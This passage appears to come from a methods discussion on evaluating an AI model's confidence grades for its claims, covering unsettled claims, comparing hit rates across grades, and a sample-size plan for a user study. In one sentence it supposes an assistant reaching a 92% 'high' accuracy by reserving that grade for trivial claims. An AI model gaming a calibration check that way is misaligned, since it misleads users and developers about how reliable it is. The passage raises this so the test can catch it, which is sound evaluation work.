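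Unsettled claims can add more uncertainty than the margin of error. If the tester had started with 240 "high" claims and couldn't settle 40 of them, the share that were true could be anywhere from 184 / 240 = 77%, if all 40 were false, to 224 / 240 = 93%, if all 40 were true, even before allowing for chance. The claims therefore need thresholds and dates from the start, like the lamp record's 5% and the evaluation due in 2028.

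Even if 92% of "high" claims hold up, the grades are nearly useless if 91% of "low" claims do too. An assistant could also reach 92% by reserving "high" for trivial claims, so the tester should compare the rates for each grade among claims of similar difficulty and report how many claims got each grade.

A last experiment would test the sceptic's view. One group of people would get plain sentences with links, another the same sentences with grades, and a third the full record. Everyone would then make a choice for which the tester knows the better option, with time to open the sources. Reliably detecting a difference between 60% and 70% good choices would take about 350 people per group. If the people with plain sentences choose just as well as the others, the assistant can leave the grades out of its answers, and the developer can keep them for testing.
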